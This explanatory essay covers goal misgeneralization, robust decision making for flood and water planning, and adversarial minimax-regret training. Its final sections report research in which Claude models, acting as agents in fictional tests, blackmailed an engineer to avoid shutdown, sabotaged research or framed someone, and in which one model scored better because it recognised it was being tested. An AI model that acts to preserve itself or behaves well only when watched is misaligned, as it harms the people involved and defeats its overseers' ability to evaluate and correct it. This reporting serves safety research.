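Some AI safety researchers dislike the word "misgeneralisation" because it suggests that there is a natural, correct way to generalise. The agent that chose the yellow gem made a mistake only if its designers wanted it to choose lines. Defenders of the word reply that programmers say software "misbehaves" when it doesn't do what they intended, and nobody takes this to mean that software has a natural, correct way to behave.

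A more substantial objection is that the term covers two problems with different solutions. A system might pursue a single goal that is a distorted version of the intended one, in which case developers need to correct its concept of the goal, including in extreme situations. Or it might have several unrelated goals that happened to balance in training, as the Keys and Chests agent perhaps did, and developers then need to get it to pursue a single goal. Critics add that humans did not misgeneralize the goal of reproduction when they invented contraception, because evolution had never given them that goal.

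They also worry that the word makes the problem sound like a lack of intelligence, which better models will fix. A capable model may understand what its developers meant and still pursue something else. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans using a world model and a separate reward model. Improving the world model should reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is biased, the system will only become better at planning towards the wrong goal.

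*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* avoids much of this dispute by defining the failure in terms of which policies are optimal for which goals. Let U be the training objective and V some other goal. The training environment is ambiguous between them if, under every training distribution, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. V diverges substantially from U if, under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for V is very poor for U. An agent misgeneralizes if it is optimal for U throughout training but is optimal for some V and very poor for U under new distributions.

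This definition judges "wrong" by the training objective, so it doesn't require a natural way to generalise. It covers both an agent with a distorted concept and an agent balancing several drives, as long as the agent's behaviour is optimal for some other goal. This settles what the word refers to, but it doesn't answer the practical objection, because developers still need to know which of the two problems they have.

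The definition is also strict. Real agents are rarely optimal, and some of the standard examples don't involve complete ambiguity. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, and it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. They point out that its training contained enough information to tell the goals apart, but an agent with the wrong goal still performed well enough. The definition also needs to limit which goals count. Any behaviour is optimal for a goal that treats every outcome as equally good, so without a limit, an agent stuck in a corner could meet the definition. Langosco's prior probabilities are one way to exclude such contrived goals.

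The same paper proves that if training can produce any agent that is optimal in an ambiguous environment, it can produce one that misgeneralizes. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The proof doesn't establish how likely misgeneralization is, because real training favours some solutions over others, but it shows that correct rewards cannot rule it out while the environment remains ambiguous.

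Some ambiguities are much harder to remove than CoinRun's. Suppose developers train a system to judge whether computer code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts that all happen to be right. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These goals lead to different answers only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin, but these developers can't simply add such code to the training data, because the engineer would label it wrongly.

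## How does robust decision making choose a plan without a forecast?

In robust decision making, planners test several plans against many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. An engineer who can't tell a long wet spell from a changed climate still has to choose a height for a levee. With this method, they can compare heights without first deciding which explanation is right.

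Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, developed robust decision making around 2000 as an alternative to "predict-then-act" planning, in which analysts agree on a forecast and then find the best plan for it. Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, in *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, warn that predict-then-act planning encourages scientific advisers to sound more confident than they are. They would rather seek agreement on what to do, which is often easier than agreeing on the facts because people who dispute the forecast may still accept the same plan.

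### From a first plan to a better one

Planners first list their goals, the actions they could take and the uncertainties they can't control, then choose a computer model that connects the three. For a levee, the goal might be a low total cost of construction and flood damage, and the uncertainties might include future rainfall and how much upstream farmland becomes suburbs.

They then propose one or more plans, often including the one their organisation already has, and simulate each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures. A future is one combination of values for the uncertain quantities, such as 10% less rain with 20% more people. Each future has to be plausible, but it doesn't need a probability. The model's parameters can vary too. A hydrologist could include every parameter set that fits the river's record, as GLUE does, instead of relying on one that may fit for the wrong reasons.

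Next, the planners look for the conditions under which each plan fails and compare the plans' strengths and weaknesses. They use the results to revise the plans, then test the new versions the same way.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early example in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two. A search program chose 1,611 sets of model parameters, each describing a possible future, to represent a much larger range of possibilities. They measured each policy's regret (its shortfall from the best policy) in every future. Only then did they consider probabilities, mapping which policy would do better for different odds of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from textbook assumptions. The combination was preferable if both probabilities were moderate or high, so people with quite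 different views of the odds could have agreed on it. Finally, they searched the futures they had left out for counterexamples and found none.

### Scenario discovery

Thousands of simulations produce a long list of futures in which a plan failed, and a planner can't do much with the list itself. Scenario discovery is a statistical search for a short description of those futures, such as "rainfall drops by more than 10%". Analysts judge a description by two measures:

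- Coverage is the share of all the plan's failures that fit the description.
- Density is the share of the futures fitting the description in which the plan fails.

Machine learning researchers call these measures recall and precision. In the made-up example below, a water plan fails in 50 of 200 futures, and each row adds a condition to those in the row above.

| Description | Futures that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
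|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any future | 200 | 50 | 100% | 25% |
| Rainfall drops by more than 10% | 80 | 44 | 88% | 55% |
| Imported water also drops by more than 20% | 45 | 36 | 72% | 80% |
| Less water also seeps into the ground | 30 | 28 | 56% | 93% |

Each added condition raises the density but leaves out more of the failures. A planner might well stop at two conditions, which describe most of the failures without too many false alarms. One common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, builds such a sequence automatically. It starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims off a thin slice, such as the wettest 5%, choosing the slice whose removal raises the density most. The analyst then decides where in the sequence to stop.

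Density depends on which futures the analysts chose to simulate, so it is not the probability that the plan will fail in the conditions described. If they had included more futures just past the 10% line, where the plan often survives, the density would have been lower.

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams in the western states, began exploring these methods in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, according to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022). The study used 23,508 futures. Its analysts found that the river's lower basin was vulnerable if the long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was an eight-year drought with flow averaging less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Managers can measure both quantities, so they also know what to watch.

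### Three ways to choose a levee

Suppose a town is choosing between three levee heights and considers only three possible futures. The table gives the total cost of construction and flood damage in millions of dollars, with the regret in brackets. Bold marks the best result under each rule. The expected costs assume an 80% chance of the mild future, a 15% chance of the moderate one and a 5% chance of the severe one.

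| Levee | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Largest regret | Worst cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 (0) | 40 (10) | 100 (50) | 50 | 100 | **19** |
| Medium | 25 (15) | 30 (0) | 60 (10) | **15** | 60 | 27.5 |
| High | 45 (35) | 45 (15) | 50 (0) | 35 | **50** | 45.25 |

In the severe future, the high levee is the cheapest, at 50. The low levee costs 100, so its regret is 50. The minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the medium levee. Minimising the worst cost leads to the high levee, even though it would cost 35 more than necessary in the mild future. Minimising expected cost leads to the low levee.

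If the town trusts those probabilities and can afford a loss of 100, the low levee is a good choice. If it doesn't trust them, it can ask how wrong they would have to be to change that choice. If the moderate future stays three times as likely as the severe one, the medium levee has the lowest expected cost once the probability of the mild future falls below about 54%. The high levee has the lowest expected cost only if the severe future is more than 60% likely. Residents who put the mild future at 80% and residents who put it at 40% would then know that they disagree about which side of 54% it falls on. Both groups could probably rule out the high levee unless they were especially worried about the worst case.

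Analysts can use minimax regret in robust decision making, but they more often count the futures in which a plan's regret stays below some limit, which gives less weight to the single worst case. With a limit of 15, the medium levee passes in all three futures and each of the others passes in two.

### The Inland Empire's water plan

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency serves a growing region of Southern California. In 2005 it got slightly more than half of its water from local groundwater, a third from imports and about 1% from recycling. It planned to use 75% more groundwater and over six times as much recycled wastewater by 2025. The agency was confident that this plan would work in the climate of the past, but had not yet considered a changed climate.

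RAND tested the plan in a project sponsored by the National Science Foundation and described it in a research brief, excerpted in VerdeXchange News' *RAND Releases Report*. Climate scientists first combined projections from 21 global models. According to these projections, summers would almost certainly be warmer by 2030, and winter precipitation could rise by about 10% but was more likely to fall, by up to 20%. The researchers turned the projections into hundreds of sequences of monthly weather. They also varied assumptions such as how quickly the recycling programme would grow and how much rain would seep into the groundwater basin. They measured the cost of supplying water up to 2040 plus the cost of any shortages, which they priced at about 2.5 times the current cost of imports.

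They compared nine plans. One was the 2005 plan with no changes. Four immediately added measures such as capturing more storm water, and then stayed fixed. The other four could add measures later if the agency's five-year average surplus of supply over demand fell below a threshold.

The unchanged 2005 plan led to unacceptably high costs in nearly 120 of 200 futures. Taking all the extra measures at once removed almost all of these failures. *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change* (2010) reports that just allowing the plan to update itself eliminated 72% of them, leaving about 30. A more ambitious strategy eliminated over 80%. It expanded a groundwater storage programme and sped up recycling immediately, then added water efficiency and storm-water capture if shortages seemed likely.

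Scenario discovery showed that the unchanged plan was likely to be too expensive if precipitation fell a lot, climate change cut imports more than expected, and less rain reached the groundwater, all at once. This helped the agency see when each measure would be useful. The storage programme, for instance, would help in a temporary drought but not if precipitation declined permanently.

The agency's choice was easier than many. It expected many local sources to become cheaper than imports, so acting early would reduce its costs as well as its risks. Acting early mainly demanded staff time and political goodwill, to which the model did not assign a dollar value. The case therefore shows well how to find a plan's weak points, but it is a weaker test of how to choose a plan when protection is expensive.

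It is also unclear how much the analysis influenced the agency's decisions. *Embracing Uncertainty* (Raucher and Raucher, 2015) reports that the results led the agency to expand and speed up its investments in recycled water and groundwater desalination, but also that the additional analysis did not affect its final decision. Richard Atwater, the general manager at the time, wasn't sure whether support for the plan had grown because of the results or because a respected organisation had led the discussions.

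The agency's decision-makers had compared robust decision making with two alternatives. They rejected a version that gave each scenario a probability, because they didn't believe the probabilities. They rated robust decision making as slightly more useful than ordinary scenario planning, which considers a handful of futures, but its charts were hard to read and it needed consultants and a lot of computing. According to Raucher and Raucher, the method produced a short list of threats for the agency's nine original scenarios but not for an expanded set of more than 2,000. (RAND's brief, by contrast, reports the three conditions from an analysis of 200 cases.) If a plan can fail in many unrelated ways, there may be no short list that covers them.

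Afterwards the agency chose scenario planning for its future work, but it later went back to working with RAND and using large sets of futures. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency's *Integrated Water Resources Plan* (2016) uses 106 climate scenarios, in which temperatures rise by 0.5–3.5°F by 2040 and precipitation has no clear trend. Its stated principle is to plan for a "deeply uncertain future".

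### When the list changes the answer

A planner who avoids probabilities still has to decide which futures to include, and that decision can determine which plan is chosen. If the town leaves out the severe future, the largest regrets become 10 for the low levee, 15 for the medium and 35 for the high, so the choice under minimax regret is the low levee. If the town instead adds an extreme future in which the three levees cost 200, 140 and 70, the largest regrets become 130, 70 and 35, and the choice is the high levee. Leaving a future out has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, but any future that is included can determine the choice, however unlikely it is.

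Defenders reply that they expect the first list to be incomplete. Participants can propose new futures and plans at every stage, and a computer can search for cases that overturn the provisional choice, as Robalino and Lempert's did. This is an advantage over stopping at the first forecast, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to put in the model. Somebody must also decide when a future is too far-fetched to include.

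The choice also depends on which plans are considered. Suppose the town could also buy out every house on the flood plain for 70, and the national government would refund 50 of that in the severe future. The buyout would cost the town 70, 70 and 20 in the three futures.

| Option | Regret in mild | Regret in moderate | Regret in severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low levee | 0 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
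| Medium levee | 15 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| High levee | 35 | 15 | 30 | **35** |
| Buyout | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Minimax regret now picks the high levee instead of the medium one, even though the town doesn't choose the buyout and the levees cost the same as before. The buyout is the cheapest option in the severe future, so adding it increases the levees' regret there. Expected cost and worst cost don't have this problem, because an option's score under those rules doesn't depend on the alternatives.

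Mogensen and Thorstad compare this with a spoiler candidate, whose entry into an election changes which of the other candidates wins. They regard it as a strong reason not to define acceptable performance by regret. Planners can often divide one policy into several variants or combine several into one, and this arbitrary choice shouldn't affect which policy they adopt. The RAND researchers use regret because decision-makers want a choice that won't look foolish later compared with the available alternatives. That explains why regret appeals to officials, but it doesn't show that the high levee has become a better choice for the town.

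Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a fixed threshold instead. The planner decides in advance what result is good enough and picks the plan that achieves it in the most futures. They think this also suits catastrophes better, since an unavoidable disaster has zero regret but is still a disaster. In the levee example, adding the buyout would no longer change the ranking of the levees. But the town would have to choose the threshold carefully, because the ranking depends on it. The medium levee meets a limit of 30 in the most futures, the high levee meets a limit of 50 in the most, and the two tie at 60. A threshold is easiest to defend when it corresponds to something real, such as the most the town can borrow.

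### Robustness and expected value

Some philosophers doubt that planners need a special rule for deep uncertainty. John Broome, writing about climate policy, recommends making the best estimate of the probabilities and maximising expected value. A planner who does this can still give large losses extra weight. If a loss of 100 would bankrupt the town, the planner can count it as far more than ten times as bad as a loss of 10, and may therefore prefer a higher levee.

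The case for robustness is that the evidence may allow many estimates, and a plan that is best under the best estimate could be disastrous under most of the others. The RAND researchers accept that planners should optimise when they know the risks well, and recommend robustness only when they don't. Someone who follows Broome could reply that a good estimate already averages over the other possibilities.

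Another objection is that robustness may rely on hidden probabilities. To say that a plan does well in "most" futures, a planner has to count them, and Mogensen and Thorstad note that this looks very much like treating each future as equally likely. In the levee example, with a regret limit of 10, the low and medium levees each pass in two of the three futures. If an analyst replaces the mild future with ten nearly identical versions of it, the low levee passes in 11 of 12 futures and the medium levee in only two, although nothing about the river has changed. Minimax regret avoids this objection because duplicates don't affect the largest regret, but it is more sensitive to extreme futures.

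One possible reply is to count probability distributions instead of futures. A plan would then be robust if its expected result were acceptable under most of the distributions that fit the evidence. But weighting the distributions may reduce them to a single probability. Someone who gives equal weight to a 5% and a 15% chance of the severe future seems committed to a 10% chance. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that this follows only if one of the distributions is the correct one. If the evidence is too vague to support any exact probability, the weights measure how widely a plan is acceptable, not how likely each distribution is to be true. They aren't sure how persuasive this answer is, and they admit that it doesn't work for counting futures, because exactly one future will happen.

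They also argue from voting that plans acceptable on many distributions are preferable to plans that are the best on many. In this analogy, each distribution is a voter. If 60% favour a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% favour a tax alone, the combination wins. But if the combination comes in two versions that get 30% each, the tax alone wins with 40%. Letting each voter approve every acceptable option avoids this. The argument supports looking for acceptable plans over counting first places, but it doesn't show that either method is better than using expected value.

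There is still too little evidence about outcomes to settle the dispute, because planners have used these methods mainly for decisions whose consequences will take decades to appear. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the case for robustness has to rest largely on whether its principles seem reasonable.

Perhaps the best defence of robust decision making is that it is mainly useful for setting up a decision, rather than for choosing between plans. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that decision theory usually starts from a finished table of options, possible states of the world and consequences, like the levee table. Robust decision making is mostly a way of building such a table. Its developers have said that it identifies the main trade-offs for people to consider but does not determine the best strategy. On this view, a planner could use scenario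 discovery to find which uncertainties matter, improve the plans, and still choose between them by expected value. This answers much of the philosophical criticism, although the planner still has to decide what counts as failure in order to run the search.

### Info-gap theory and decision scaling

Two related methods also start from a plan and look for what would make it fail. Info-gap decision theory, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim, begins with a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result. The planner calculates how wrong the estimate could be before each plan missed that minimum, and chooses the plan that tolerates the largest error. If engineers estimate the 1% flood at 1,000 cubic metres per second, a levee design that works up to 1,300 is more robust than one that works up to 1,100. The method needs no probabilities, but it measures robustness only outwards from the estimate, which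 is a poor starting point if it may be badly wrong.

Decision scaling reintroduces probabilities at a late stage. Helgeson explains it with a simplified example from 2012 based on Boston's reservoirs. The researchers counted the system as adequate if it had at least a 95% chance of fully meeting demand in any given year. They used a model to find which combinations of temperature and precipitation would push that chance below 95%. The warmer the climate, the more precipitation the reservoirs would need. A line on a graph divided the possible climates into "too dry" and "wet enough".

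Climate scientists then only have to judge how likely the future climate is to fall on the dry side of the line, which they may be able to do more credibly than predict the region's weather in detail. But "too dry" includes both climates in which the system just misses its target and climates in which it runs out of water. The dividing line also applies only to the existing reservoirs, so the planners would have to draw a new one for each expansion they considered.

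## Can training against worst cases prevent wrong goals?

Training against worst cases can in principle prevent wrong goals, if it can reach situations that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy and the reward is correct in those situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved this for an idealised form of training, and practical approximations of it usually helped when they tested them on small mazes. They define the worst cases as the situations where the agent's regret is largest, so their training applies minimax regret, the rule that favoured the medium levee.

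### How a good average can hide a wrong goal

An agent plays many levels of a game. Its return in a level is its total reward there, with later rewards counting slightly less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than some amount C. As before, α and β are the shares of distinguishing levels in training and deployment. Here β is larger than α, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

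Standard reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average return over the training levels. It rarely finds the very best policy, so suppose it finds some policy whose average is within ε of the best. By the first theorem, if α is no larger than ε, that policy could be one that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, with these losses compared with the best policy:

- average loss in training: at most α, and therefore at most ε
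- average loss in deployment: more than β × C

The policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C in each distinguishing level, and those make up a share β of the levels.

Suppose 0.1% of training levels are distinguishing (α = 0.001), training gets within 0.01 of the best average (ε = 0.01), every level in deployment is distinguishing (β = 1), and C is 0.8. An agent that ignores the intended goal loses at most 0.001 in training, a tenth of the error allowed in training. In deployment it can lose more than 0.8 out of a possible 1.

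More distinguishing levels would help. If α were 0.0125, an agent that lost more than 0.8 in each distinguishing level would lose more than 0.01 on average, so training could no longer settle on it. But training could still settle on an agent that pursued the proxy in half of those levels.

The theorem shows that training could produce such an agent, but not how likely this is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left inductive biases out of the mathematics.

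### What minimising the largest regret guarantees

Now suppose training minimizes the agent's largest regret, again to within ε. By the second theorem, every agent this training could produce comes within ε of the best possible average return in deployment. In the example, the agent would lose at most 0.01, whatever the value of α, instead of more than 0.8.

The theorem assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the level it is in. A single policy can then be optimal in every level, for instance by going to the middle or the end depending on where the coin is. That policy has zero regret in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. An agent whose maximum regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, including all the levels it meets in deployment. This argument doesn't depend on what the proxy goal is, so developers don't have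 to know it. The argument also covers capability failures, because an agent that got stuck would have a large regret too.

The guarantee is strong partly because it assumes that a much harder kind of training succeeds. An agent whose average performance is within 0.01 of the best can still fail totally in 1% of levels, which a largest regret of 0.01 rules out. The search for bad levels also has to be thorough, because the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ if the search finds only levels whose regret is within δ of the largest.

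This protection weakens further if the agent can't see what it needs to. Suppose two mazes look identical, but the agent has to turn left in one and right in the other, and it scores 1 for the correct turn and 0 for the wrong one. Turning at random gives it an expected regret of 0.5 in each maze, and no policy has a lower maximum regret. Minimising the largest regret then gives the agent no reason to reduce its regret below 0.5 in any other maze, so it could go on pursuing a proxy goal that leaves it with a regret of 0.4. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined version of the rule could correct this.

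The simpler method of training on the levels where the agent's return is lowest fails because the lowest returns come from impossible levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in a maze, typically about 80% of the levels the search collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The agents didn't learn to do well even in ordinary mazes. An impossible level has zero regret, since no policy could do better, so a search for high regret skips it. Mogensen and Thorstad objected to regret in planning because it leaves out unavoidable disasters, but leaving out impossible levels helps in training because the agent has nothing to learn from them.

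### Searching for levels with high regret

Developers usually prepare agents for varied conditions through domain randomization, drawing training levels at random from a fixed distribution. The agent learns to maximise its average return over that distribution, so the first theorem applies.

Adversarial environment design adds a second program, the adversary, which keeps changing the mix of levels to raise the agent's regret. Researchers have promoted it mainly as a way to make training more efficient and agents' skills more robust, but it might also correct a wrong goal. If an agent ignores the coin, its regret is high in levels where the coin is somewhere unusual, so the adversary supplies more of those levels until the agent learns to look for the coin.

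Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two adversaries. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay (PLR), keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It switches between generating new levels from the original distribution and training the agent on stored ones. It runs the agent on the new levels without training it and stores those with the highest estimated regret. When it trains the agent on stored levels, it updates their estimates. ACCEL also makes a dozen small random edits, such as adding a wall, to the levels it has just used for training, and stores the edited levels if their regret is high.

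Both adversaries need to estimate regret, which requires knowing how well the best policy would do in a level. The researchers tried two ways to estimate this. The practical one uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. The other, which they call an oracle, calculates the true maximum. Although the mazes were small, in the hardest of the three games the program checked 21,600 possible orders of collecting objects for each level.

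### Results in three mazes

The agent was a mouse on a 13-by-13 grid with random walls. The researchers based the three games on those of Langosco and colleagues. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also used 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents mostly on distinguishing levels.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed |
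|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | About 10% |

Below those shares, agents trained by domain randomization did well in ordinary levels but pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones, so the failure was goal misgeneralization rather than a loss of skill. In CoinRun, a 2% share had made a large difference, so the share needed seems to vary widely between games.

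The adversaries generally needed far fewer distinguishing levels than domain randomization did. In the corner game, both worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, with either estimate of regret. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried. By a rough calculation from their settings, a training run in the corner game generated about 1.6 million levels. At the lowest share, about 16 of these would have been distinguishing, and ACCEL with the oracle could produce more by editing them. Domain randomization still failed with about 16,000 distinguishing levels.

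Training for longer did not fully make up the difference. In the dish game, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should reduce ε. But at lower shares, domain randomization still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most of the adversarial methods had done after 200 million. The adversarial methods took roughly twice as much computing time per step, so they needed much less computing time overall than training with domain randomization for over seven times as many steps.

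Inductive bias also had a large effect in the dish game. The researchers had encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's observations and the cheese's position only once, to make the dish easier to learn. When they encoded each once, all the methods were fairly robust, even with few levels that distinguished the dish from the cheese. The extra copies of the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the adversarial methods. An adversary may therefore be most useful when a proxy is easier to learn than the intended goal, which is when Langosco and colleagues expect misgeneralization.

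### Where the adversaries failed

The second theorem holds for any share of distinguishing levels, but most of the practical methods failed when the share was low enough. PLR can only replay levels it has already seen. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could copy and vary a distinguishing level but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization in the corner game even with no distinguishing levels in the original distribution. So the failures came largely from limits on which levels the adversary could construct.

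ACCEL with the practical estimate of regret had a different weakness in keys and chests, where it did worse than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels in that game have few chests, so the mouse rarely achieves a high return in them by luck. The estimate compares the agent's average return with its own best return so far, which may be well below the best possible return if the agent has always pursued the wrong goal. Suppose the best possible return in a distinguishing level is 0.9, but the agent has never scored above 0.3 and now averages 0.25. Its true regret is 0.65, but the estimate is only 0.05. An ordinary level in which the agent once scored 0.9 and now averages 0.8 would have a higher estimate, 0.1, so the adversary would choose that level instead.

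Good averages could also hide particular failures. The researchers took one maze, placed the cheese in each of 122 positions, and mapped how well individual agents did. Agents trained with the more advanced methods reached the cheese in more positions, but some still failed in certain ones. This is a small fault in a maze agent, but it would matter much more if the few remaining failures were the most harmful ones.

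### Reachable situations and correct rewards

The method doesn't require anyone to identify the distinguishing situations in advance, but training must be able to present them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think simulators and learned models of the world make this realistic for many tasks. If no distinguishing situation is available before deployment, an adversary can't find one. They point to other approaches for that case, such as having an agent ask an expert when it meets something unfamiliar.

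Some situations may be impossible to include in training, however good the simulator is. A developer could hardly give an AI system real, irreversible control over a company as a test, and a capable system might recognise a simulation of such control. The essay *Returning to ARC* describes developers' tools for controlling how models generalize as "very crude", and warns that training on behaviour has no way to penalise some unwanted behaviours. It gives, as a personal guess, a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. The reason behind that guess also applies to the second theorem, whose guarantee does not cover situations outside the space that the adversary searches.

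The reward must also be correct in the situations the adversary finds, and this may be the harder condition to meet. In the earlier code-checking example, a system learns from an engineer's verdicts. If the engineer is wrong about one program in 1,000, a system that always reports the truth loses only 0.001 of its average reward, so ordinary training may not change it. But its apparent regret on those programs is as large as possible, so an adversary would concentrate on them, and training would teach the system to repeat the engineer's mistakes. The arithmetic is the same as in the example with α = 0.001, except that training on the rare cases now instills the wrong goal.

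This follows from how the method works, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test it. They acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in unusual cases, and suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in those cases and encourage safe behaviour instead. A developer using an adversary today would be wise to have people check the levels it selects most often, since high regret can come from a faulty agent or a faulty reward.

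### Comparison with scenario discovery

An adversary's search resembles scenario discovery, though this comparison is an inference that Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not make. Both are ways to look for failures without first estimating how likely they are. Both can also miss a danger that the planners' model or the level generator leaves out.

Scenario discovery gives planners a short description of the failures, and the planners then decide how to revise the plan. An adversary instead passes its levels straight to the training process, so the agent can change without anyone learning what was wrong with it. Developers could plausibly gain from doing both. If they ran scenario discovery on an agent's failures and found that it failed whenever the cheese was more than a few squares from the corner, they would have a good idea of which proxy it had learned. They could then check whether the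 rewards in those levels were correct before training on them.

Minimax regret is also more attractive for agents than for levees because an agent can adapt to the situation it sees. The town had to choose a height before it knew which future would come, so even the medium levee was a compromise. If it had known the future, it could have built the best levee for that future and had no regret. Similarly, an agent that can see the coin can do well in unusual levels without giving up anything in ordinary ones. The objection that one extreme future can determine the choice is therefore much weaker for agents. It is somewhat stronger if the agent can't see what matters, or if it is too small or has too little training time to learn every case.

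### What carries over to language models

The same method would be difficult to apply to a large language model. Nobody can calculate the best possible response to an open-ended request, so regret would be harder to estimate than in keys and chests, where the practical estimate already failed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that more capable AI systems should also be more capable adversaries, better at finding or inventing rare situations with high regret. This seems reasonable, but finding those situations doesn't solve the problem of judging what the model should have done in them.

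More simply, developers already find situations where a model behaves badly and train it to behave well in them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how far such training carries over to other situations. Their results help show whether correcting a model's known failures also corrects its unknown ones, but they don't test either theorem, because the study used no regret-seeking adversary.

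The failures came from tests in which Anthropic's Claude models acted as agents in fictional dilemmas. For example, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. They think that when the model was placed in a dramatic situation as an agent, it reverted to what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

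Researchers trained Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved on three tests covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Size of training set | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Behaving well in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
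| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The first attempt had surprisingly little effect, although every example showed the model resisting a temptation much like those in the tests. Examples in which the model also explained its values worked far better. The advice set was the most efficient, even though the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The set's quality depended heavily on a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why). Without that step, the rate was 19%.

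Results on tests unlike any of the training sets matter more. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in an older version of that audit. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved in situations far from its training much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

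A developer who trained with an adversary could run into the same problem if the adversary kept finding one kind of dilemma. The risk is lower for adversaries that search widely, since the training that failed to carry over used a single narrow family of scenarios. Still, there is no clear definition of the full range of dilemmas for a language model, as there was for the maze levels.

Two other kinds of training carried over to the tests. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In another, the researchers added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety training. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour on the tests improved somewhat faster. The benefits of the documents also lasted through later reinforcement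 learning. That is encouraging, given that an early proxy can survive later training, but the reinforcement learning in that experiment targeted harmlessness, so it wasn't training the model towards conflicting behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards, and they say they don't fully understand why the methods work.

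Low scores on such tests can also mislead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests partly because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate was about 8%. An adversary that trains a model on invented dilemmas could therefore teach it to behave well only when a situation looks invented. Real dilemmas would then be the first theorem's distinguishing situations, and training would contain almost none of them.

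More recently, Lindsey (2026) at Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* found both narrow and broad effects depending on the training data, so Lindsey's report is consistent with it, but suggests that broad effects are hard to achieve reliably. Lindsey also notes that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That makes it harder to reward a model for having good reasons, which seemed to help in the experiments with Sonnet 4.

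However, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the problems, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to audits lasting several turns of conversation, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also did better than those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten problems had public benchmarks, so somebody had found situations that revealed them before the agents began.

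## How do adaptive pathways decide when to change course?

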